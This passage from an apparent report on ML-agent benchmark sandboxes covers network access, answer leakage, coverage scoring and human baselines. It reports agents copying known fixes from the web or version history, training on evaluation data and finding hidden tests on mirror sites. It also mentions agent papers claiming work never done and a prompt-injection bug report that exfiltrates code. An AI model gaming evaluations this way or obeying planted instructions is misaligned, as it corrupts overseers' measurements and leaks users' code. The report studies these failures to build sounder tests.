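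Submitting official models throughout would have earned 51.1%, far above any agent's average. The benchmark forbids this because it measures skill at training. Outside the benchmark, using an official model would often be the right decision. An engineer who needs a small model that follows instructions should download one that already does, rather than spend ten hours training a worse one.

Test data can also be hard to recognise. On Hugging Face, the evaluation questions for the function-calling test are in a section labelled "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on them. The team counts this as cheating but says the agent often failed to recognise what the data were. A hurried engineer could make the same mistake. In another case, an agent downloaded a public programming dataset that contained problems derived from HumanEval. A network policy that blocked the benchmark's own page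 would not have stopped agents from submitting the official model or using this dataset.

OWE-Bench prevents one of these problems in its chess task, where the agent cannot swap in another model because it never handles the final one. The agent sends training data to a separate service that holds the model, trains it and passes it on for grading.

### How much leaked answers raise scores

The best measurements of leakage come from general programming. SWE-bench and its variants use real bugs from public software, as do the OpenSWE tasks in which Avalon's agents fetched fixes from GitHub. The official fix is usually online, and some sandboxes also include it by mistake in the project's version history.

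*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) reports that the coding-tool company Cursor audited 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro. Another language model read the records without seeing which attempts had passed, and classified 63% of the successful ones as having retrieved the known fix. Across all attempts, the agent had found the fix on the public web in 57% and in the version history in 9%. Cursor then removed the history and blocked all network access except to package registries. Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

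Successful attempts that retrieved the fix made up about 55% of all attempts (63% of the 87.1% that succeeded). If copying had been the only way to solve those tasks, the score would have fallen by about 55 points. It fell by 14, so Opus could apparently have solved around three quarters of them without the answer. The share of copied answers therefore greatly overstates how much copying raises the score, although a copied answer is still useless as evidence of skill.

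The stricter sandbox also blocked legitimate lookups, such as reading documentation, so leakage may not explain the whole 14-point drop. The OWE-Bench result suggests that such lookups account for little of it, but OWE-Bench's tasks differ from bug fixes.

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a smaller test. Its agent, which used Qwen3.8-27B, solved 39 of 60 SWE-bench Pro attempts in an open sandbox and copied answers in 19. With the history removed and the network closed, it solved 30 and copied none. Sixty attempts are too few to estimate the difference precisely.

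### Leaks without a network

In 17 of the 19 attempts in which the Arctic-SWE agent copied answers, it used the version history already inside the sandbox, so closing the network would not have stopped it. Two other papers measured how scores changed when later history was removed. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that scores fell by 6.9 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 3.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.3 for GPT-5.4. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compares eight models on 300 tasks in several programming languages. None scored higher after the removal, and the largest fall was 8.0 points, for Claude Opus 4.7.

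The table gives selected results from the tests that report scores both before and after.

| Source | Benchmark | What the team closed | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | SWE-bench Pro | Web and history | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| | | | Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| | SWE-bench Multilingual | Web and history | Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| | | | GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% |
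| | | | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | SWE-bench Pro (60 attempts) | Web and history | Qwen3.8-27B | 65.0% | 50.0% |
| *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* | SWE-bench Pro | History only | Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% |

Leakage can change how models rank as well as their scores. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 was about three points ahead of Opus 4.6 in the open sandbox and more than four points behind it in the closed one.

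Jain concludes that newer and more capable models copy answers more often, though the increase is smaller for GPT models. The Opus 4.6 results are a reason for caution in comparing models across studies. Its SWE-bench Pro score fell by less than one point in Cursor's test, which closed both routes, but by 6.9 points in the test that closed only one. The two teams used different agent software and probably different instructions, and instructions can matter a great deal. Cursor's agents tried to copy answers more often when told to keep working without stopping. When the other team told agents to inspect the version history, two Qwen models scored 17 and 21 points higher with the later history available than without it.

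The sandbox can also prompt an agent to look for an answer. In one of Cursor's tasks, the agent tried to reproduce a bug from 2019 with a copy of the program that the sandbox's builders had installed after the fix. When the bug did not appear, the agent concluded that someone had already fixed it, so it searched for the fix.

### Blocking the answers but not the search

Some evaluators block the web entirely, accepting that agents lose some information. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) notes that some bug reports link to pages or images that an agent cannot open, but its research team considers leakage the greater risk. The team also bans two commands for reading version history. Where it cannot disable them, it counts any successful run that used them as a failure. This penalises an agent that used them only to find out why someone had changed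 a line, which engineers normally do.

*BeyondSWE* (2026) describes a less drastic approach. Some of its tasks need information from outside the project, such as a guide to upgrading a library. One version of the agent can search the web and open pages, but a block list covers the project's own addresses on code-hosting sites. Comparing this agent with one that has no search estimates how much lookup helps when the most obvious answers are unavailable.

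A block list can still miss copies of the answer. One agent in Cursor's audit found the hidden tests and the official fix on a page that mirrored the benchmark. Jain prefers tasks from private code, because their fixes were never public and agents can use the web as they would in ordinary work.

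## Judging whether a sandbox matches the work

Whether a sandbox matches real ML work depends on the job. The engineer who sorts customer messages needs a pretrained classifier, while someone who writes fast GPU code may need little more than documentation and the right hardware. A sandbox builder can compare a sandbox with a particular job in four steps:

1. List what an engineer would look up, download or ask for.
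2. Mark how much of each item the sandbox supplies, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).
3. Give each item a weight for its importance to the job.
4. Check the sandbox for help that an engineer doing the same work would not have.

The first three steps give the sandbox's coverage, meaning the weighted share of the engineer's needs that it supplies:

coverage = Σ (weight × supply) / Σ weight

This score excludes extra help because extra help cannot make up for a missing resource. For example, a sandbox that lacks documentation but contains a leaked answer differs from the job in two ways.

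### An illustration from interviews

Coban and colleagues interviewed 18 ML developers, who named the sources they would use for an imagined project. If each source is weighted by the number of developers who mentioned it, the weights of the nine sources add up to 103.

| Sources | Mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Blogs (16), Stack Overflow (14), papers (11), videos (10), documentation (10), code repositories (9) | 70 | 68% |
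| Books | 6 | 6% |
| Colleagues (17), own earlier code (10) | 27 | 26% |

An agent with open web access has about 68% coverage, or slightly more if some of the books are online. The last 26% is not available on the public web.

Stored copies cover much less. Documentation alone accounts for 10 of the 103 mentions (10%), and adding Stack Overflow raises the total to 24 (23%). A web snapshot can also cover less than the live web. OWE-Bench's snapshot returns only page text, so if an agent got nothing from videos, the snapshot would cover 60 mentions (58%).

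These percentages only illustrate the method, because mentions do not measure importance. Someone who reads blogs every day counts the same as someone who opens one a year. The formula also treats sources as independent, but participants often found code repositories through links in blogs and papers, so repositories would be less useful in a sandbox without those links. The nine sources leave out the notes that eight participants kept on their work.

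### One essential file

Suppose two sandboxes contain the message-sorting task. In sandbox A, the agent can search and read the web but cannot download anything. Sandbox B has no network connection, but its builder has stored the documentation and the pretrained classifier in it. On the interview counts, A scores 68% and B scores 10%.

Adding the classifier to the list with a weight of w changes the scores:

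A = 70 / (103 + w)

B = (10 + w) / (103 + w)

B scores higher than A only if w is greater than 60. No item can get more than 18 mentions, because there were only 18 participants, and only four of them mentioned looking for a pretrained model of any kind. Even at w = 18, A scores 58% and B scores 23%. Yet an agent can do the engineer's job in B but has to train a model from scratch in A.

Giving the file a larger weight would correct the ranking here, but there is no good way to decide whether it is worth 50 blog articles or 500. It is simpler to mark some items as essential and reject any sandbox that lacks one, whatever its coverage. An item is essential if the agent cannot replace it from memory or with its own code in the time available. These are mostly model weights, particular datasets and some compiled libraries. Coverage is then useful for comparing the remaining sandboxes.

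### Evidence for the weights

The most direct way to test how much the other items matter would be to remove one resource at a time and compare scores. This would take many trials, since OWE-Bench's main experiment took 2,080 to test web search alone.

Records of blocked requests are much easier to collect. When the firewall on GitHub's Copilot coding agent blocks a request, the agent's pull request gets a warning that lists the blocked address and the command that made the request. OpenAI (2026) logs its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, partly to see how often the network controls block a request or require approval.

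A sandbox builder could collect similar records from a few trial runs and read what each agent did next. If the agent abandoned its plan after failing to download a model, that model should get a high weight. If it carried on without a blocked page, the page probably mattered little. But these records miss needs that never lead to a request. An agent that knows it is offline may not try to download anything, and one that doesn't know a library has changed has no reason to look up the change.

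### Help that an engineer would not have

Access to the scoring program can also give agents unrealistic help, though less obviously than published solutions do. Engineers rarely know in advance how well their work will perform in use, yet some benchmarks let agents query the final grader while they work. OWE-Bench instead lets agents test their work on sample cases and scores them on hidden ones. Cole and colleagues found that models scored an average of 18 points lower on the hidden cases and overestimated their own hidden scores by 21 points. An agent that could query the grader would have discovered much of this gap before submitting.

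Detailed instructions, such as the methods named in BixBench3's tasks, also help the agent. Koch and colleagues explain that an agent that used a different but valid method could score poorly, because its output is compared with the published results. They accepted some unrealistic help in exchange for automatic scoring.

Checking for leaks takes both software and people. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can build AI agents for businesses, such as one that reviews supplier invoices. Before the test data become available, the system shuts down the container in which the model worked, in case a program left running there could reach them. An automated scan of the files, model calls and logs flagged 348 possible leaks, but people who read the flagged passages found no real ones. The team had deliberately made the scan oversensitive, and it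 flagged even the phrase "ground truth".

An existing answer may or may not be unrealistic help, depending on the job the test represents. For example, an engineer who finds a published fix for a bug should install it.

### What agents can remember

Coverage describes how closely a sandbox's conditions match an engineer's, but it does not predict how many points an agent will lose when the match is poor. Agents may remember much of what people look up. This is a good argument for offline tests, and it is consistent with OWE-Bench, where search had a negligible effect.

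Models' memory is less reliable for code that changes. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 29 versions of the Python libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. Accuracy on unchanged functions was about the same for old and new releases. For functions that developers had added, removed or modified, accuracy fell toward the newest releases, and even the strongest models scored 7 to 10 points lower than on unchanged functions. How close a release came to the end of a model's training did not explain the decline. A sandbox builder therefore can't assume that a model knows a release well just because the release came out before training ended.

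Putting the right documentation in the prompt raised accuracy on library calls by 10 to 20 points. Stating the library's version made no measurable difference. *NovelAPIBench* (2026), a test of unfamiliar library functions, also finds that documentation helps, especially runnable examples and explicit descriptions of a function's interface. But models did better when given the right material directly than when relying on retrieval.

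The models in LibEvoBench had no tools, so the gap would probably be smaller for an agent that can run its code and fix errors. Even so, testing offline is likely to reduce an agent's performance only a little on tasks that use long-established functions and more on tasks that use recent ones, so builders should give documentation more weight when a task uses recent functions.

### Tasks without published answers

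Answer leakage is the main argument for closing a sandbox, but the risk depends as much on the task as on network access. Most public benchmark tasks have answers online, while new work usually doesn't.

Evaluators can recreate the conditions of new work by choosing unsolved tasks. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, for unpublished ideas that would extend one of the scientists' own papers. Agents had to carry out the research and write the new paper. The team let them use the internet because the scientists knew of no published version of any of the 15 studies, and because it considered online information essential to research.

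This approach takes a lot of expert time. The scientists also had to define what a successful paper must contain, and they made 112 edits to the task descriptions and scoring criteria. The benchmark's openness may not last, because the team has published the agents' work and future agents with web access could find these earlier attempts at the same problems.

### The networks commercial agents use

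Another argument for closed sandboxes is that agents often have restricted network access in real work too. The default settings of commercial products support this. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* and OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describe the cloud versions of the companies' coding agents, and Anthropic's *Network requirements* covers Claude Science, a product for scientific analysis.

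| Product | What the agent's commands can reach by default |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, cloud version | Package registries, code-hosting sites, cloud services and other listed sites |
| Claude Science | Package registries, GitHub, arXiv and scientific databases |
| Codex, cloud version | Nothing, though setup scripts have full access before the agent starts |
| Codex on the user's computer | Nothing |
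| GitHub Copilot agent | GitHub services, package registries and operating-system packages |

Codex users can switch on a ready-made list of sites for common software dependencies. This list and Anthropic's two lists all omit Hugging Face, Stack Overflow, and the documentation sites of PyTorch and scikit-learn. An agent could still find some documentation on GitHub. Based on the interview counts, documentation and code repositories would give a coverage of at most 19 of 103, or 18%. If the engineer gave her task to one of these agents with its default settings, its commands could not download her classifier from Hugging Face.

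The companies restrict access mainly for security. OpenAI gives the example of a bug report with hidden instructions that make the agent send private code to an attacker. Answer leakage is not a concern in deployment, so the agent does not need to avoid existing solutions.

Some agents can also search the web through separate tools. OpenAI's staff use Codex with web search limited to the company's stored copies of pages, and the agent needs approval to contact unfamiliar sites. This setup is similar to an evaluation sandbox with a web snapshot and an allow-list, except that OpenAI can update its copies.

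Default settings are weak evidence of how ML engineers work. Users can add sites or allow full access, and adding Hugging Face to Claude Code's list takes one line. The defaults are also meant for general programming. Claude Code's cloud machines have about 16 gigabytes of memory and 30 gigabytes of disk space, so they can't store a 42-gigabyte model, the mean size of Hugging Face downloads in 2025. Anthropic recommends running larger jobs on the user's own hardware, where the agent uses that machine's network.

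### Colleagues and internal code

Companies with restricted networks often replace some of what they block. All three vendors let customers add their own addresses, such as a private package registry. A sandbox that copies only the restriction is therefore more limited than the workplace it represents. For example, a company might block the public web but give its engineers documentation, their own earlier code and access to colleagues. By the interview counts, those resources cover 37 of 103, or 36%, while a closed sandbox with only documentation covers 10%.

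Colleagues are harder to reproduce in a sandbox than a company's old code. AppSci-Bench uses a language model to play a business customer, who describes the job in general terms and gives details only when the agent asks. The best model, Claude Opus 5, obtained 65% of the relevant requirements, while human participants obtained 83%, typically after more than 20 exchanges with the simulated customer. Agents do not always make good use of the resources they are given, and the OWE-Bench agents that rarely searched are another example.

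The simulated customer only partly replaces a colleague. It can answer questions about what the business wants, but the developers in Coban's study also consulted experts, who may know why a method failed last year. If the sandbox's builder has notes from earlier projects, a second simulated person could use them to supply some of that knowledge.

### Predicting performance at work

The best setting also depends on what evaluators want to learn. If a company wants to predict how an agent will perform in its own environment, the sandbox should have the same network policy the agent will have when deployed. This policy may be stricter than the one for the company's engineers, and an agent that does well with the open web could fail behind a default allow-list.

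The sandbox should also contain the internal code, packages and documents that the agent will be able to use. Tasks from the company's recent projects are best, because they resemble the work to come and their answers are not public.

A sandbox needs representative tasks as well as a network that matches the work. The OWE-Bench team accepted 26 of the roughly 400 proposed tasks that passed automated checks. It rejected tasks on which a frontier agent already did well, so Cole and colleagues warn that the scores do not describe performance on typical engineering work. An agent that scores 50% on OWE-Bench may do much better on a company's routine jobs.

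### Comparing agents with people

Comparing an agent with human competitors is fair only if both have similar resources. The Kaggle competitors in MLE-bench could read public discussions while they worked, but not the explanations that winners gave afterward. An offline agent can read neither, while an agent with access to today's web can read both.

Evaluators can instead match conditions by restricting what people can use. In *The Synthetic Web* (2026), which tests agents on an artificial internet, people answered 50 questions with the same search tool as the agents and no outside web. This served its purpose, which was to check that the questions were answerable. For ML engineering, the same approach would measure how well people do an unfamiliar job, without the sources they normally rely on.

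*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks evaluators to state how much time participants in the human baseline had and what resources they could use, such as the internet. It warns that if participants were badly equipped or unmotivated, the baseline may be too low, which would exaggerate the risk from AI.

Most developers now ask AI for answers, so a realistic human baseline should normally include an AI assistant. In AppSci-Bench, two people attempted each of the seven tasks using Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, and Srivastava and colleagues compared them with an agent that used the same model on its own. The people could question the simulated customer and explore the same development systems as the agent, but could not open the benchmark's code repository.

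| Task for the AI agent they built | Two human attempts | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Review supplier invoices | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Summarise customer calls | 0.45, 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Find policy violations in documents | 0.43, 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Make slides | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Handle airline bookings | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Answer questions about customer records | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Help bank customers | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.09 |

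People averaged 0.58 across all seven tasks and the agent averaged 0.54. With so few attempts, that difference is too small to show which did better. On several tasks, the gap between the two people's scores was larger than the gap between their average and the agent's. People also had a flexible four-hour limit while the agent had a fixed three-hour limit, and the agent's averages include only successful attempts.

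Because both sides used Opus 4.8, the comparison mainly estimates what a person adds to the model and does not show how the agent compares with an unaided engineer. *CentaurEval* (2025) covers both questions for programming tasks. Its 45 participants worked with and without an AI assistant, and the researchers also tested the AI with almost no human help. Comparing the three conditions shows how much the person and the AI each gain from working together. An ML evaluation with this design would need enough people to solve each task with and without the AI, and nobody should attempt the same task twice.

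### Estimating the most an agent can do

Some evaluators want to find the upper limit of an agent's ability, for example to judge whether it could do dangerous work. Missing resources are a serious problem for them, because a low score could mean that the agent lacked a file rather than the ability. They should allow broad web access, downloads and plenty of computing power, even if few engineers have as much, while isolating the sandbox from systems the agent could harm. The tasks need to be new, or the score may reflect someone else's solution.

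*Into the Unknown* is close to this setting. Lee and colleagues gave agents open internet access, no time limit and, for the six studies that needed them, eight H200 GPUs. They restarted agents that stopped early, for up to five rounds. But none of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed a check for problems such as claims of work the agent had never done. A lack of web access cannot explain these failures, so they are better evidence of the agents' own limits than failures in a closed sandbox would be.

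Repeated attempts also raise the upper estimate. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 54.6% on OWE-Bench, but 68.3% when the researchers took the best of its eight attempts at each task. Choosing the best attempt requires the hidden scores, which a company would not have. On 21 of the tasks, agents could score their own work on sample cases. A random attempt by one of the 14 models earned 25.8 points on average on these tasks. The attempt with the highest score on the sample cases earned 32.2, and the best attempt earned 38.0. The 32.2 figure is the fairest guide to what a company could expect from running an agent eight times, while 38.0 is the better estimate of the agents' best performance.
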